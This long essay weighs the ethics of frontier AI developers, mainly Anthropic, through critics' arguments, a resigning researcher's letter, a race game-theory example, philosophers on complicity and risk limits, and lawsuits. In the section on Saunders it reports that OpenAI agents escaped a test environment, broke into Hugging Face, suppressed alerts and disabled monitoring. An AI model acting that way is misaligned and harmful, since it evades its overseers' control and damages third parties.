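In a 2025 forum post, a critic argued that Anthropic's founders had done most of the damage before the company existed. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, two forerunners of the model behind ChatGPT. In January 2020, he and three other future co-founders of Anthropic published a paper on scaling laws, which describe how a language model improves with more data, computing power and parameters. The critic quoted Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a book about OpenAI. By her account, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on ten thousand advanced chips at once, when people thought a few dozen was a lot. He argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as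 possible but not release the result immediately.

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, which led DeepMind to put more resources into language models. Researchers at Google and Meta asked their bosses for more resources too, but mostly didn't get them until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The critic guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle had removed most of the obstacles.

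If Hao's account is right, the belief that somebody else was about to do the same thing anyway was probably false in 2020. That is a serious point against the people who relied on it at the time, but a weaker one against Anthropic. Its founders did this work at OpenAI, along with colleagues who never joined Anthropic, and OpenAI would still have had GPT-3 if the founders had all retired afterwards. The critic admitted that the post wasn't a balanced analysis. An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 replied that many of its factual claims were wrong and that Hao wasn't a reliable source on the company.

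The episode is more useful as a test of judgement. According to the critic, Amodei's group expected to get ahead, withhold the models and use the time to make them safe. Then OpenAI released GPT-3 commercially, against Amodei's wishes. The plan depended on controlling what happened after the capability existed, which the group couldn't do. Anthropic's leaders control its releases, but still not how rivals react to them.

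Jaan Tallinn, the investor mentioned in the last section who hoped to displace careless investors' money, replied in the post's comments. He wrote that critics usually assume, wrongly, that AI would have arrived much more slowly without his investment. He argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so if he had refused, Anthropic would have found the same amount elsewhere, perhaps on better terms, and he wouldn't have had the proceeds to spend on AI safety. He had worried that investing would signal approval, which was one reason another potential investor had turned Anthropic down. But when he tried to imagine a world in which he had refused too, it didn't seem obviously better.

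Tallinn's reply is a convincing defense of his own investment. It defends Anthropic less well, because the company can be hard to replace even if each of its investors was easy to replace. If capital was so plentiful, a new company with famous founders probably added a competitor to the field instead of displacing one.

A careful company may also make building AI more respectable. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a debate in which Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, complained that when people who sincerely fear AI build it anyway, they make it seem acceptable for anybody to do so. That effect would be almost impossible to measure, and it would grow with the company's reputation for responsibility.

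The premises about influence and speed therefore conflict, because a company closer to the front sets a more influential example but also puts more pressure on everyone else to speed up. Mowshowitz made this objection to *Part 2* on 3 December 2026. He wrote that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that this encourages its rivals to do both. He thinks this is a bad deal because Anthropic's "top" is still "woefully inadequate", and because a company can set the same example from second or joint first place.

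Mowshowitz and Amodei disagree here mainly because they disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe. Amodei believes good choices can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. If careful work is enough, spreading careful habits through the industry could easily be worth a few months of acceleration. If it isn't, the whole industry could adopt Anthropic's habits and still fail, and the acceleration would bring that failure sooner. Mowshowitz says he can't find an explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why Amodei expects to notice in time if it can't.

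### Zarkesh's letter

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) explained why he had left Anthropic about three months earlier. He had joined in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and come to lead an internal infrastructure team. He left partly because he "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed". He dated the letter 26 November and updated it on 1 December, when it began to attract attention.

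Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic's founders were sincere, that the company selects for altruistic people, and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. He worries about what such people will do once they believe that their company is more likely than its rivals to do good. Keeping it ahead becomes an altruistic goal, and compromises on safety that serve it become easier to justify. He says the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. He was disturbed by how hard it was to justify any decision that risked falling behind.

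Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with important alignment research and real sacrifices, including a delay in training its next model, according to a Chinese report by 杨 (2026), *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火*. But he thinks its competition has pushed OpenAI and Google to concentrate more on recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic may have helped Chinese developers through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He may be right, since he has had hundreds of conversations since he left, many with people at other labs, but he can't know what happened inside other organisations as directly as he knows what Anthropic was like.

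In remarks that IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, Zarkesh also argues that Anthropic pushes the frontier largely because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. He says this gives its staff a reason to keep thinking badly of their rivals, because if OpenAI turned out to be serious about safety, they would have to reconsider whether their own speed was doing any good.

In a recent example he gives, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and suggested that the industry could use it to track progress and pace itself, as Mowshowitz describes in *AI #197*. Zarkesh says that people at Anthropic are too ready to see such disclosures as competitive tactics, and he thought Amodei was dismissive for giving this one a single sentence in an essay. He argues that it's hard to lead people by example after alienating them,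 and he wants Amodei and Altman to talk more. He now thinks that he was too prejudiced against Altman, and that he only noticed how far Anthropic had shaped his judgement after he left.

The closest thing to an answer is in Amodei's *Part 2*, though he published it on 30 November, a day before the updated letter, so it isn't a reply. He admits that Anthropic has imperfectly handled the tension between leading and accelerating and has made many mistakes, but says it has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. That is a reasonable response to the charge that Anthropic never risks falling behind, but it doesn't answer the charge that Anthropic misjudges its rivals, because people can make real sacrifices for safety and still be unfair to their competitors.

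### How two careful companies can trap each other

OpenAI's staff can make the same four-premise argument about Anthropic. Suppose two companies both want only to avoid catastrophe, and each makes the following invented estimates of the risk:

| | The rival goes slowly | The rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **The company goes slowly** | 5% | 20% |
| **The company goes fast** | 12% | 15% |

If the rival goes slowly, the company should too, because a 5 percent risk is better than 12 percent. If the rival goes fast, the company should also go fast, because 15 percent is better than 20. Both companies can therefore end up going fast, at three times the risk of both going slowly, even though neither is greedy. Neither can lower the risk by slowing down alone.

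Each company has to guess what the other will do. If p is the probability that the rival goes slowly, the expected risk is 20 − 15p percent for a company that goes slowly and 15 − 3p percent for one that goes fast. Going slowly carries less risk when p is above 5/12, or about 42 percent. A company that gives its rival a 40 percent chance of restraint will therefore race, and its rival will take this as confirmation of its own suspicions.

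The companies in the table also disagree with each other, though they may not notice. Each thinks it would be much less dangerous to be the only fast one (12 percent) than to let the rival be the only fast one (20 percent), and they can't both be right. If they instead considered each other equally careful and put both figures at 16 percent, going slowly would be better whenever the rival had more than about an 8 percent chance of doing the same. Because each believes it is the more careful one, that threshold rises to 42 percent. This is roughly what Zarkesh is worried about, and it happens here without either company compromising on safety for money.

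More competitors make it harder. Suppose a company has four rivals, and a single fast one is as dangerous as the rival in the table. If the company thinks each independently has an 80 percent chance of going slowly, the chance that all four do is only 41 percent, just below what the company needs.

Trust can solve the problem only while each company would prefer to go slowly if it knew that the other would. If being the only fast company also brought in so much money and prestige that its leaders would accept more than seven extra points of risk, they would go fast even if they were certain that the rival would be slow. Outside inspectors and published training data can reassure a company that is racing out of fear, but they can't do much to slow one that wants the money and prestige. This is an argument for binding rules such as the ones Amodei now proposes.

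### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

Philosophers argued about this kind of reasoning long before AI companies used it. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers George a job, and he learns that if he refuses, the job will go to a man without his scruples who will pursue the research with more zeal. If only the consequences count, George should obviously accept. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George's deepest convictions as just one more item to add up.

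Anthropic's founders were in a similar position to George, but their argument requires more of them. George does good by working less eagerly than the other man would. A company that believes it needs to be at the frontier has to work at least as hard as its rivals while being more careful than they are.

Jonathan Glover's "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), the classic discussion, distinguishes two meanings of the phrase. It can mean that somebody else will do it if I don't, or that my contribution is too small to matter. To counter the second, Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch. They feel guilty, so the next week each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls, which hold a hundred beans each. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers are just as hungry as before.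 Glover concluded that we should count a tiny share of a harm rather than treat it as nothing. An engineer who excuses her work because it brings dangerous AI forward by only an hour is reasoning like the bandits in the second week.

Glover was more sympathetic to the replacement argument, because he judged acts largely by their results. If somebody else really would do the same thing, refusing doesn't prevent it. He was wary of the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's opposing view, that you should refuse to take part in a lie even if it will triumph without you. Held strictly, that view can mean putting your own moral purity above other people's welfare. But Glover also warned that people overlook side effects. Refusing may encourage others to refuse, and joining may make joining seem normal, which is Shapira's complaint about Anthropic.

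Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) against judging each act only by the difference it makes on its own. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither gunman made him worse off, since he would have died anyway. But it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

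In the two-company example, the companies together raise the risk from 5 to 15 percent by going fast. Each can truthfully say that, by its own estimates, the risk would have been 20 percent if it alone had held back. On Parfit's view, that doesn't clear them of blame. It also doesn't follow that either should slow down alone, since by its own estimates that would make things worse. But each can offer to slow down if the other will, let the other check that it has, and take such offers seriously. A company that does none of this can't fairly blame its speed on its rival, because it never found out whether the rival would have agreed to slow down.

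## Limits on the risk a developer may impose on others

Suppose a company runs a chemical plant beside a town of 10,000 people. Each year there is a 1 percent chance that a tank will burst and the gas will kill everyone in the town, or 100 expected deaths a year. The company also gives most of its profits to charities, which save 300 lives a year in other countries with the money. It easily passes the net-benefit test. But if the residents complained about the tank and the directors responded by describing their donations, the residents would be right to be furious.

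Some people judge AI developers by the danger they impose on others rather than by the developers' net benefit, just as the residents judge the plant.

### Consent, compensation and offsetting

The residents did not consent to the risk, but a rule against imposing any risk without consent would forbid almost everything, including driving, which slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. Robert Nozick believed that people have strong rights against being harmed. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked how small the chance of violating someone's rights has to be before taking that chance no longer violates them, but he couldn't find a principled threshold.

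Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, suggested a way around this in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He thinks everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that a fair social system of risk-taking can override a person's right if the system works to their advantage. Driving can meet this condition because we each accept the danger from the other's car and both get to travel. The plant doesn't meet it, because the donations go to people other than the residents it endangers.

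Frontier AI is harder to classify. A farmer in Malawi might gain a lot if it leads to better medicine, but she has no say in how much risk the developers take and isn't allowed to endanger them in return.

Nozick also asked whether we could let people impose harms as long as they paid for them afterwards. One of his objections was that people would live in fear even if they knew they would be compensated. Another is that nobody can compensate the dead, and after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Insurance might also fail to cover disasters well short of extinction. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 10 November 2026 that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

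A company could instead pay people in advance for bearing the risk. If everyone accepted $10,000 for a 1 percent chance of death, which is far less than American regulators would consider fair, paying eight billion people would cost $80 trillion. That is well over half of the world's annual economic output.

The remaining possibility is to offset the risk. In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (2022), Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity ask whether someone may do something that would be too risky on its own if they also do something that removes an equal amount of risk. They answer that this is sometimes permissible, and apply the question to people who pay to offset their greenhouse gas emissions.

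The plant's donations don't reduce the risk to the town, so they offset nothing for the people in danger. But suppose the company also repaired a crumbling dam above the town, and this removed at least as much risk of death as the tank created. The company would then have a much better defence, because no resident would be in more danger than before it arrived. The residents could still object if the company could easily have fixed the tank as well.

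A developer that says it makes its rivals safer is claiming to offset the risk it creates, like a company that endangers people but also repairs a dam that threatened them. If the developer is right, it protects the same people it endangers, and from the same kind of death. But the offset counts only if the older danger actually falls. The company can inspect the dam, whereas the developer relies on its competitors to follow its example, and it can be much less sure that they will than that its own models exist.

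### Saunders's margin

William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years on how to control AI systems smarter than people, and resigned in 2024. Later that year, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, he proposed eight principles for decisions that could lead to disaster. One is not to impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. He thinks it's unsafe just to pick whatever seems to have the best consequences, because your picture of the world may be wrong and the people around you may have influenced it. He gives the example of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler from getting the atomic bomb first.

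Saunders wants the benefits to exceed the costs by a margin that allows for mistakes in the calculation. He thinks benefits of 1.1 times the costs aren't enough, but ten times might be if you're confident you haven't made a tenfold error. He also wants benefits and costs to be assessed with equal rigour, and independent people to review the calculation.

The developer in the earlier invented example reduced the risk from its rivals by five percentage points and added four of its own. Counting only catastrophe, its benefits are 1.25 times its harms, so it passes the net-benefit test but fails Saunders's principle badly. To reach a tenfold margin with the same effect on its rivals, it could add no more than half a percentage point of risk.

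One reader objected that a tenfold margin would cripple many developers, but said it might still be good policy. Saunders apparently agreed that he shouldn't apply the ratio to percentage points of extinction risk, and suggested something closer to a 95 percent chance of being net positive, after allowing for bias. That is still demanding, because if the error again has a standard deviation of four points, a developer would need an estimated risk reduction of about 6.6 points to be 95 percent sure that it was helping at all.

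Saunders also ranks the kinds of evidence. A mathematical proof of safety would be best, but he thinks it's impossible for AI. Below that, he puts a solid theory of the technology and a safety case (a structured argument that a system can't do anything dangerous) that scientists broadly accept and tests support. Near the bottom, he puts cases where a system has behaved dangerously and its developer has patched it without understanding the cause. He finds this unacceptable where a catastrophe is possible, because nobody knows how many similar faults remain.

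This ranking helps judge what happened at OpenAI in 2026. In July its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by publishing technical reports and strengthening its safeguards. But California's attorney general points to OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The two problems may have had different causes, but OpenAI evidently didn't yet understand one failure well enough to prevent others like it.

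Saunders's principle is weaker than an absolute limit, because a large enough benefit can justify a large risk. He would prefer a safety case showing that the risk is acceptably low, however useful the system is. He settled for weighing safety against benefits because he doubts we'll understand AI well enough to put such a bound on the risk.

Another of his principles comes closer to consent. He wants developers to seek the broadest legitimate authority they can for dangerous decisions, including from the public and people in other countries, and at a minimum to involve someone without a conflict of interest. This requires much less than everyone's agreement, but is more realistic.

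Saunders began thinking about the principles while OpenAI was drafting its safety framework. The first draft described "Critical" systems, which might, for example, set off runaway self-improvement, but it didn't rule out releasing them. A senior executive asked staff whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued against allowing this, and he credits OpenAI with then committing not to release systems rated High or Critical until it had reduced the risk. He remained uncomfortable that the chief executive would be the main judge of whether the company had reduced the risk enough.

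The executive's question makes sense if net benefit is the only standard, since someone can always imagine a case where releasing a dangerous system does more good than harm. The limit exists because that person may be wrong, and the mistake would harm everyone else.

### The odds beside a regulator's ceiling

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial dangers, put numbers on such limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It considers a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year intolerable for members of the public who have to bear it for the wider good of society, and a risk below about 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable. In between, companies have to keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. The invented chemical plant poses a risk of 1 in 100 a year, which is 100 times the upper limit.

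Over ten years, the ceiling allows about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Saunders reached the same number by considering the first atomic test in 1945. Before the test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end all life, and they did calculations to rule it out. Saunders thinks a 1 in 1,000 chance of that would probably have been too high to go ahead.

A 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years would be ten times the British ceiling. It would also mean 80 million expected deaths, about as many as the Second World War caused.

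People inside the companies give much higher figures. Evan Hubinger's estimate of September 2026, which Davis quotes in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, was more than 10 percent within the next decade. That is more than a hundred times the ceiling, and more than 800 million expected deaths. (Davis's title comes from a goal in Anthropic's public benefit report. It isn't a claim that anyone has solved them.)

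Other insiders have given estimates in the same range, though not all for the same event. Carlsmith, in his essay on joining Anthropic, gave a double-digit probability that the technology would destroy humanity's future. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. That could include disasters that most people survive, so his estimate doesn't imply two billion expected deaths.

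The comparison with the British ceiling has weaknesses. Engineers can estimate how often tanks burst because many tanks have burst. Hubinger has no such record for superintelligence, so his number is a personal judgement, and another well-informed person could pick one a hundred times lower. A ceiling also works only if someone other than the company estimates the risk. But if a developer's own experts think the risk may be a hundred times the limit, the developer can't show that it is under the limit by pointing out that they might be wrong.

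Hubinger's 10 percent figure also covers AI from all developers. Splitting it equally among five developers would give each 2 percent, which is still twenty times the 0.1 percent ceiling. But an equal split is arbitrary, because it doesn't measure how much the risk would fall if one of them stopped.

The British ceiling also concerns the risk to one person, but it's worse for everybody to die at once than for the same number of people to die separately over many years. The regulator is stricter about large accidents, and considers one that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. An accident that killed all eight billion people would kill 160 million times as many, so if the permitted chance shrank in proportion, it would be 1 in 800 billion a year. No test could show that frontier AI meets this limit, so the limit would amount to a ban.

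### The view that no developer qualifies

If the insiders' figures are even roughly right, every frontier developer working towards superintelligence exceeds any limit on risk that we accept elsewhere. When Coxon resigned, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Even if the bet is a good one, he could still object that the companies have no right to stake other people's lives on it.

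Anthropic answered that it has some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and has always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. This is a good reply to someone who thinks Anthropic is careless compared with its rivals, but it doesn't show that the risk is within an acceptable limit, because the company with the best safeguards can still be far too dangerous. Being open about the risks doesn't reduce them, though it gives people a chance to object.

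In 2025 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would apply to every developer. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that the development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". These conditions correspond roughly to a limit on risk and a requirement of consent. By the time Mowshowitz wrote *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, more than 32,000 people had signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The organisers' polling found 64 percent of people agreed with the statement and 5 percent supported the status quo.

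Public support is the closest thing to consent that eight billion people could give, but it isn't the same as consent, since a majority can agree to put a minority in danger.

One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire and the printing press to cars and phones, had ever met the two conditions. Probably few did at the start. But the people who introduced cars didn't think cars had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and countries could limit cars after seeing the first accidents. Mowshowitz doesn't think anyone could prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level because not building it also has large downsides. He reads the statement as not restricting ordinary AI, so a developer could comply while still selling its existing models, as long as it wasn't building something that might plausibly become superintelligent.

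On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business (formerly xAI) in San Francisco. The four advocacy groups want a court order barring each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its current best model. They also want to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable ones without human control, as reported in EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

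The nonprofits rely on a California law against unfair competition, which covers unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five unlawful practices they allege: pursuing recursive self-improvement, trying to develop superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, deploying systems that hack other people's computers, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs base much of their case on the executives' own warnings, and argue that no other industry is allowed to treat dangerous products as inevitable.

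They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's health, safety or property. In California, whether an interference is unreasonable depends partly on how its harm compares with the social usefulness of the activity. So even a judge who accepted all their factual claims wouldn't necessarily apply a fixed limit on risk. The judge might instead weigh costs and benefits, with the advantage of having no financial stake in the companies.

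When Bot Mutiny reported on the suit the next day, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. The suit is evidence that people are making this argument, but it gives little indication of whether the argument is sound. It is also much easier to prove that an executive once called AI dangerous than to prove that a particular unreleased model is dangerous.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI four days later, also calling it a public nuisance, but he asked the court to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* describes two other attempts to make progress conditional on safety. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to stop it from developing self-improving models unless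 it can ensure that they're aligned with human values.

### Lives lost to delay

People who want to slow down AI have to accept that some people may die waiting for it. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about six million preventable deaths, with no benefit to offset them if the pause achieved nothing.

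But the extinction risk affects far more people. Six million is 0.075 percent of eight billion, so a year's delay would save lives overall if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Even if AI could prevent all 60 million deaths, the delay would need to lower the risk by only 0.75 points. These sums count only people alive today. Nick Bostrom also counted future generations in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

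A freeze also wouldn't remove the benefits that people already have. Davis reports that an aid team in Burkina Faso used Claude to turn clinic registers into dashboards, which showed a surge of 25,000 pneumonia cases. The order the four groups requested would leave that version of Claude running. During the delay, people would miss only the benefits that require a more capable model.

These calculations give deaths from disease and deaths from AI equal weight, which someone who believes in limits may reject. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a hospital that could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but making it would release lethal fumes into the room of a patient whom the staff couldn't move. She thought the hospital must let the five die, because our duty not to harm people is stricter than our duty to help them. On this view, the developer's duty not to kill people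 outweighs its chance to cure others, even if going ahead is expected to save somewhat more people than it kills.

Unlike the hospital, AI could benefit many of the people it endangers, which helps the developers' case. A dying patient might accept a 10 percent chance of extinction for a chance of a cure. But her healthy neighbour might not, and the developer cannot expose only the patient to the risk.

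### Limits that bind only some developers

A limit could also backfire if only one company obeyed it and less careful rivals carried on. That is a reason to apply it to all of them, as industrial limits normally do. The British regulator's safety requirements, for example, apply to chemical companies generally.

Applying a limit to everyone is difficult. The November suit covers five American developers, and a San Francisco court has little power over DeepSeek. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, called the Statement on Superintelligence counterproductive because enforcing a global ban would require an enormously powerful organisation. He also couldn't see how safety research would continue under a ban that lasted until someone had proved superintelligence safe. His critics replied that governments already ban dangerous technologies without creating such an organisation. Tristan Harris, who signed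 the statement, cited China's agreement with the United States to keep AI out of nuclear command systems as evidence that rivals can cooperate. But that agreement was much easier to reach because neither side had to give up anything it badly wanted.

Companies may also get into legal trouble if they try to agree on a limit themselves. Bot Mutiny mentions another lawsuit, which accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's renamed AI business of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development. All four are also being sued for going too fast. If a law set the limit, they would not have to negotiate it with their competitors.

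None of this brings a developer's risk under the limit. If a careless company will build another plant wherever you close yours, keeping yours open may be the best you can do for the town, but its tank is still as likely to burst. The excuse also holds only while the other company remains a threat. Saunders's remaining principles are mostly about checking that such a threat exists and stopping when it goes away.

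He considers a company to be racing if it does something that would otherwise be bad for the world because it thinks its own victory would be better than a rival's. He thinks such a company should write down beforehand when it would stop, for instance once it has a comfortable lead. It should also keep checking how close its rivals are, how much worse their victory would be, and whether they would negotiate. A company that stopped racing could stay open and make its existing models more reliable instead of building more capable ones.

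The physicist Joseph Rotblat did something similar when he left the Manhattan Project after it became clear that Germany wouldn't get the bomb. Most of his colleagues stayed. Saunders saw almost no serious effort at OpenAI to follow these principles about racing, though he gave it some credit for one alternative that came to nothing. He advises people to notice when they can't uphold their own principles, and thinks the safest default then is to leave, as he did.

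### Acting in bad circumstances

Anthropic concedes much of the case for a limit. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic wrote that a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It described its strategy as a bet that taking part is better than abstaining. It acknowledged that competition, shortages of time and resources, and immature science affect how well it can treat Claude and the rest of the world, but it took full responsibility for its actions.

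Carlsmith wrote in his essay that Anthropic itself might play a part in humanity's extinction, and that people should support efforts to stop any private company from imposing such a risk. He took a job there anyway, much as someone can support disarmament and still serve in the army while it exists.

According to the philosopher J. L. Austin, someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was wrong, while someone who excuses it admits that it was bad but denies full responsibility. Because Anthropic accepts full responsibility, it can't use its circumstances as an excuse. It can only use them as a justification, so it must again argue that the world would be worse if it stopped. Someone who believes in a strict limit on risk won't accept this argument, but someone who allows exceptions in emergencies might.

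Anthropic also helped create the competition it describes, so it can't treat all of its circumstances as bad luck. And putting up with bad circumstances is very different from trying to change them. If the plant's owners told the town that a wiser government would have closed the plant, the residents would want to know whether the owners had asked the government to close it.

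## Why power and resources raise what is owed

The residents have good reasons to expect the chemical plant's owners to ask the government to close it, even if the owners object that anyone in the town was free to ask. The owners chose to run a dangerous plant. They have the money and the engineers to fix the tank, which nobody else in town has. And a minister who ignores a resident's letter will probably take a call from the owners.

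People who expect more of AI developers than of ordinary businesses use the same kinds of argument. A company might owe much more because it chose to take part than because it is rich, or the reverse, so it helps to consider the arguments separately.

### Choosing to take part

In "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017), the philosopher Joe Horton imagined a building about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, hold open a small escape route that will save one child but crush both your arms, or hold open a bigger one that will save both children and crush your arms just as badly. You are allowed to do nothing, because losing your arms is such a large sacrifice. But if you do make that sacrifice, it seems wrong to save only one child.

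Gordon-Solmon (2020) explains that the sacrifice makes this difference because only your interest in keeping your arms entitles you to refuse. Once you've given them up, you have nothing left to protect by leaving the second child behind.

Philosophers call this a conditional obligation, a duty to do something in a certain way if you choose to do it at all. Pummer, in *Whether and Where to Give* (2016), applies the idea to charity. In a common example, $40,000 can train a guide dog for one blind American or pay for eye surgery for two thousand people in Africa. Pummer rejects the common assumption that if you may keep your money, you may also give it to any charity you like. He imagines that you can sacrifice your arm to stop either a train about to hit one person or a train about to hit a hundred. You may keep your arm, but it would be wrong to sacrifice it to save the one instead of the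 hundred. His general principle is that, all else being equal, you shouldn't do something much worse than an alternative that requires no greater sacrifice from you.

Nobody had to found an AI developer either. But a developer that could make its models much safer with no extra sacrifice, and doesn't, resembles the rescuer who leaves the second child. In the earlier invented example, the company lowered the risk of catastrophe by one point but fell five points short of what its best conduct would have achieved. The one-point reduction is enough for someone who cares only about net benefit, but someone who accepts conditional obligations will also want an excuse for the five-point shortfall. The fact that the company didn't have to exist doesn't excuse it.

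Some improvements do require this little sacrifice. Anthropic could have dropped its secret non-disparagement agreements without waiting for Nanda to ask. OpenAI could have told the senators in one sentence that it would never stop critics from selling their shares. But delaying a model means losing revenue and lead time, so the basic principle doesn't cover it. Pummer thinks the principle still holds if the better option requires slightly more sacrifice. If saving the hundred people also gave you a mild sore throat, you still shouldn't save the one instead. He finds the principle less plausible as the extra sacrifice grows, so the argument is strongest for improvements that require little sacrifice and weaker for long delays.

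The philosopher Jeff McMahan objects that this view blames the wrong person. Suppose one bystander keeps his arms and another loses hers to save one child. On this view, only the second bystander did wrong, even though she was the only one who helped. A careful developer could make a similar complaint, since critics attack it for doing too little safety research but don't criticize the thousands of rich companies that do none.

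Horton saw a related problem. If doing nothing is permissible and saving one child is wrong, it seems that a person who isn't going to save both ought to save neither, which would be terrible advice. He answered that someone willing to lose her arms ought to save both children, and if she won't, she ought to save one as the next best option.

Pummer gives a different answer in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019). He imagines one button that saves a hundred children and a second that saves the same hundred and another child's foot. Pressing either one drops you into a pit of red-hot coals. You may press neither, but if you press one, it should be the second, because it harms you no more than the first. But it would be absurd to tell someone who won't press the second button that she must let the hundred children die. Pummer concludes that an act can be wrong given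 all your options and still be permissible given that you won't take the best one.

This answers the developer's complaint well. Critics can say the company is wrong to skip cheap safety measures without implying that it should close or that it is worse than a supermarket.

Rescuers lose their arms, though, while the founders of AI companies often get rich. Muñoz, in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, discusses another of Horton's cases that is closer to the developers' situation. Bob needs $1,000 for an operation to save his eyesight. You offer him the money if he works in your sweatshop for 100 days, 16 hours a day, and he gladly accepts. The offer seems wrong even though it leaves him better off than if you had ignored him. Horton thinks ignoring him would have been wrong too. Bob's work is worth far more to you than $1,000, so you could offer him easier terms and still break even,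 and it's wrong not to spare someone serious harm when you would lose nothing by doing so. Brian Berkey's *Sweatshops, Structural Injustice, and the Wrong of Exploitation* (2019) also argues that multinational companies have positive duties to the global poor, even where workers take their jobs voluntarily and benefit from them.

If a developer makes a $5 billion profit, it could spend all of it on safety and leave its owners no worse off than if they had stayed out of the industry. They can't call that spending a sacrifice as the rescuer can with the loss of her arms. Muñoz points out that breaking even isn't always possible, and a developer that is losing money has no surplus to spend. He prefers to say that people have a prerogative to avoid large sacrifices, but not to waste a sacrifice they are making anyway.

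Entering a collapsing building also doesn't normally endanger anyone else. But suppose that running in might bring the building down on the people next door. You would then need a justification for going in at all, and saving both children might have to be part of it. A frontier developer is in that position, because its models and its effect on the AI race endanger people who never asked for its help. Good conduct is therefore partly a condition of its being allowed to take part.

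Eli Tyre's LessWrong post *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* lists conditions for supporting a developer. A comment under it argues that a company that risks everyone's lives in the hope of saving them must be more competent than whoever would probably have taken its place. On this view, the company should also step aside, or accept a smaller role, when someone better comes along.

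Being a bit better than the average replacement isn't very demanding, but stepping aside is, especially if each company believes it is the better one, as Zarkesh says his colleagues at Anthropic did. Another participant in the discussion added that people's incentives matter to whether they are a good fit for a job. By that standard, a brilliant team with a fortune in shares might be less suitable than a slightly less brilliant team without one.

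### Being able to help

You can have a duty to help without having chosen to get involved. If a child is drowning off a crowded beach, the strongest swimmer seems to have a greater duty to go in than everyone else, though she did nothing to put the child in danger.

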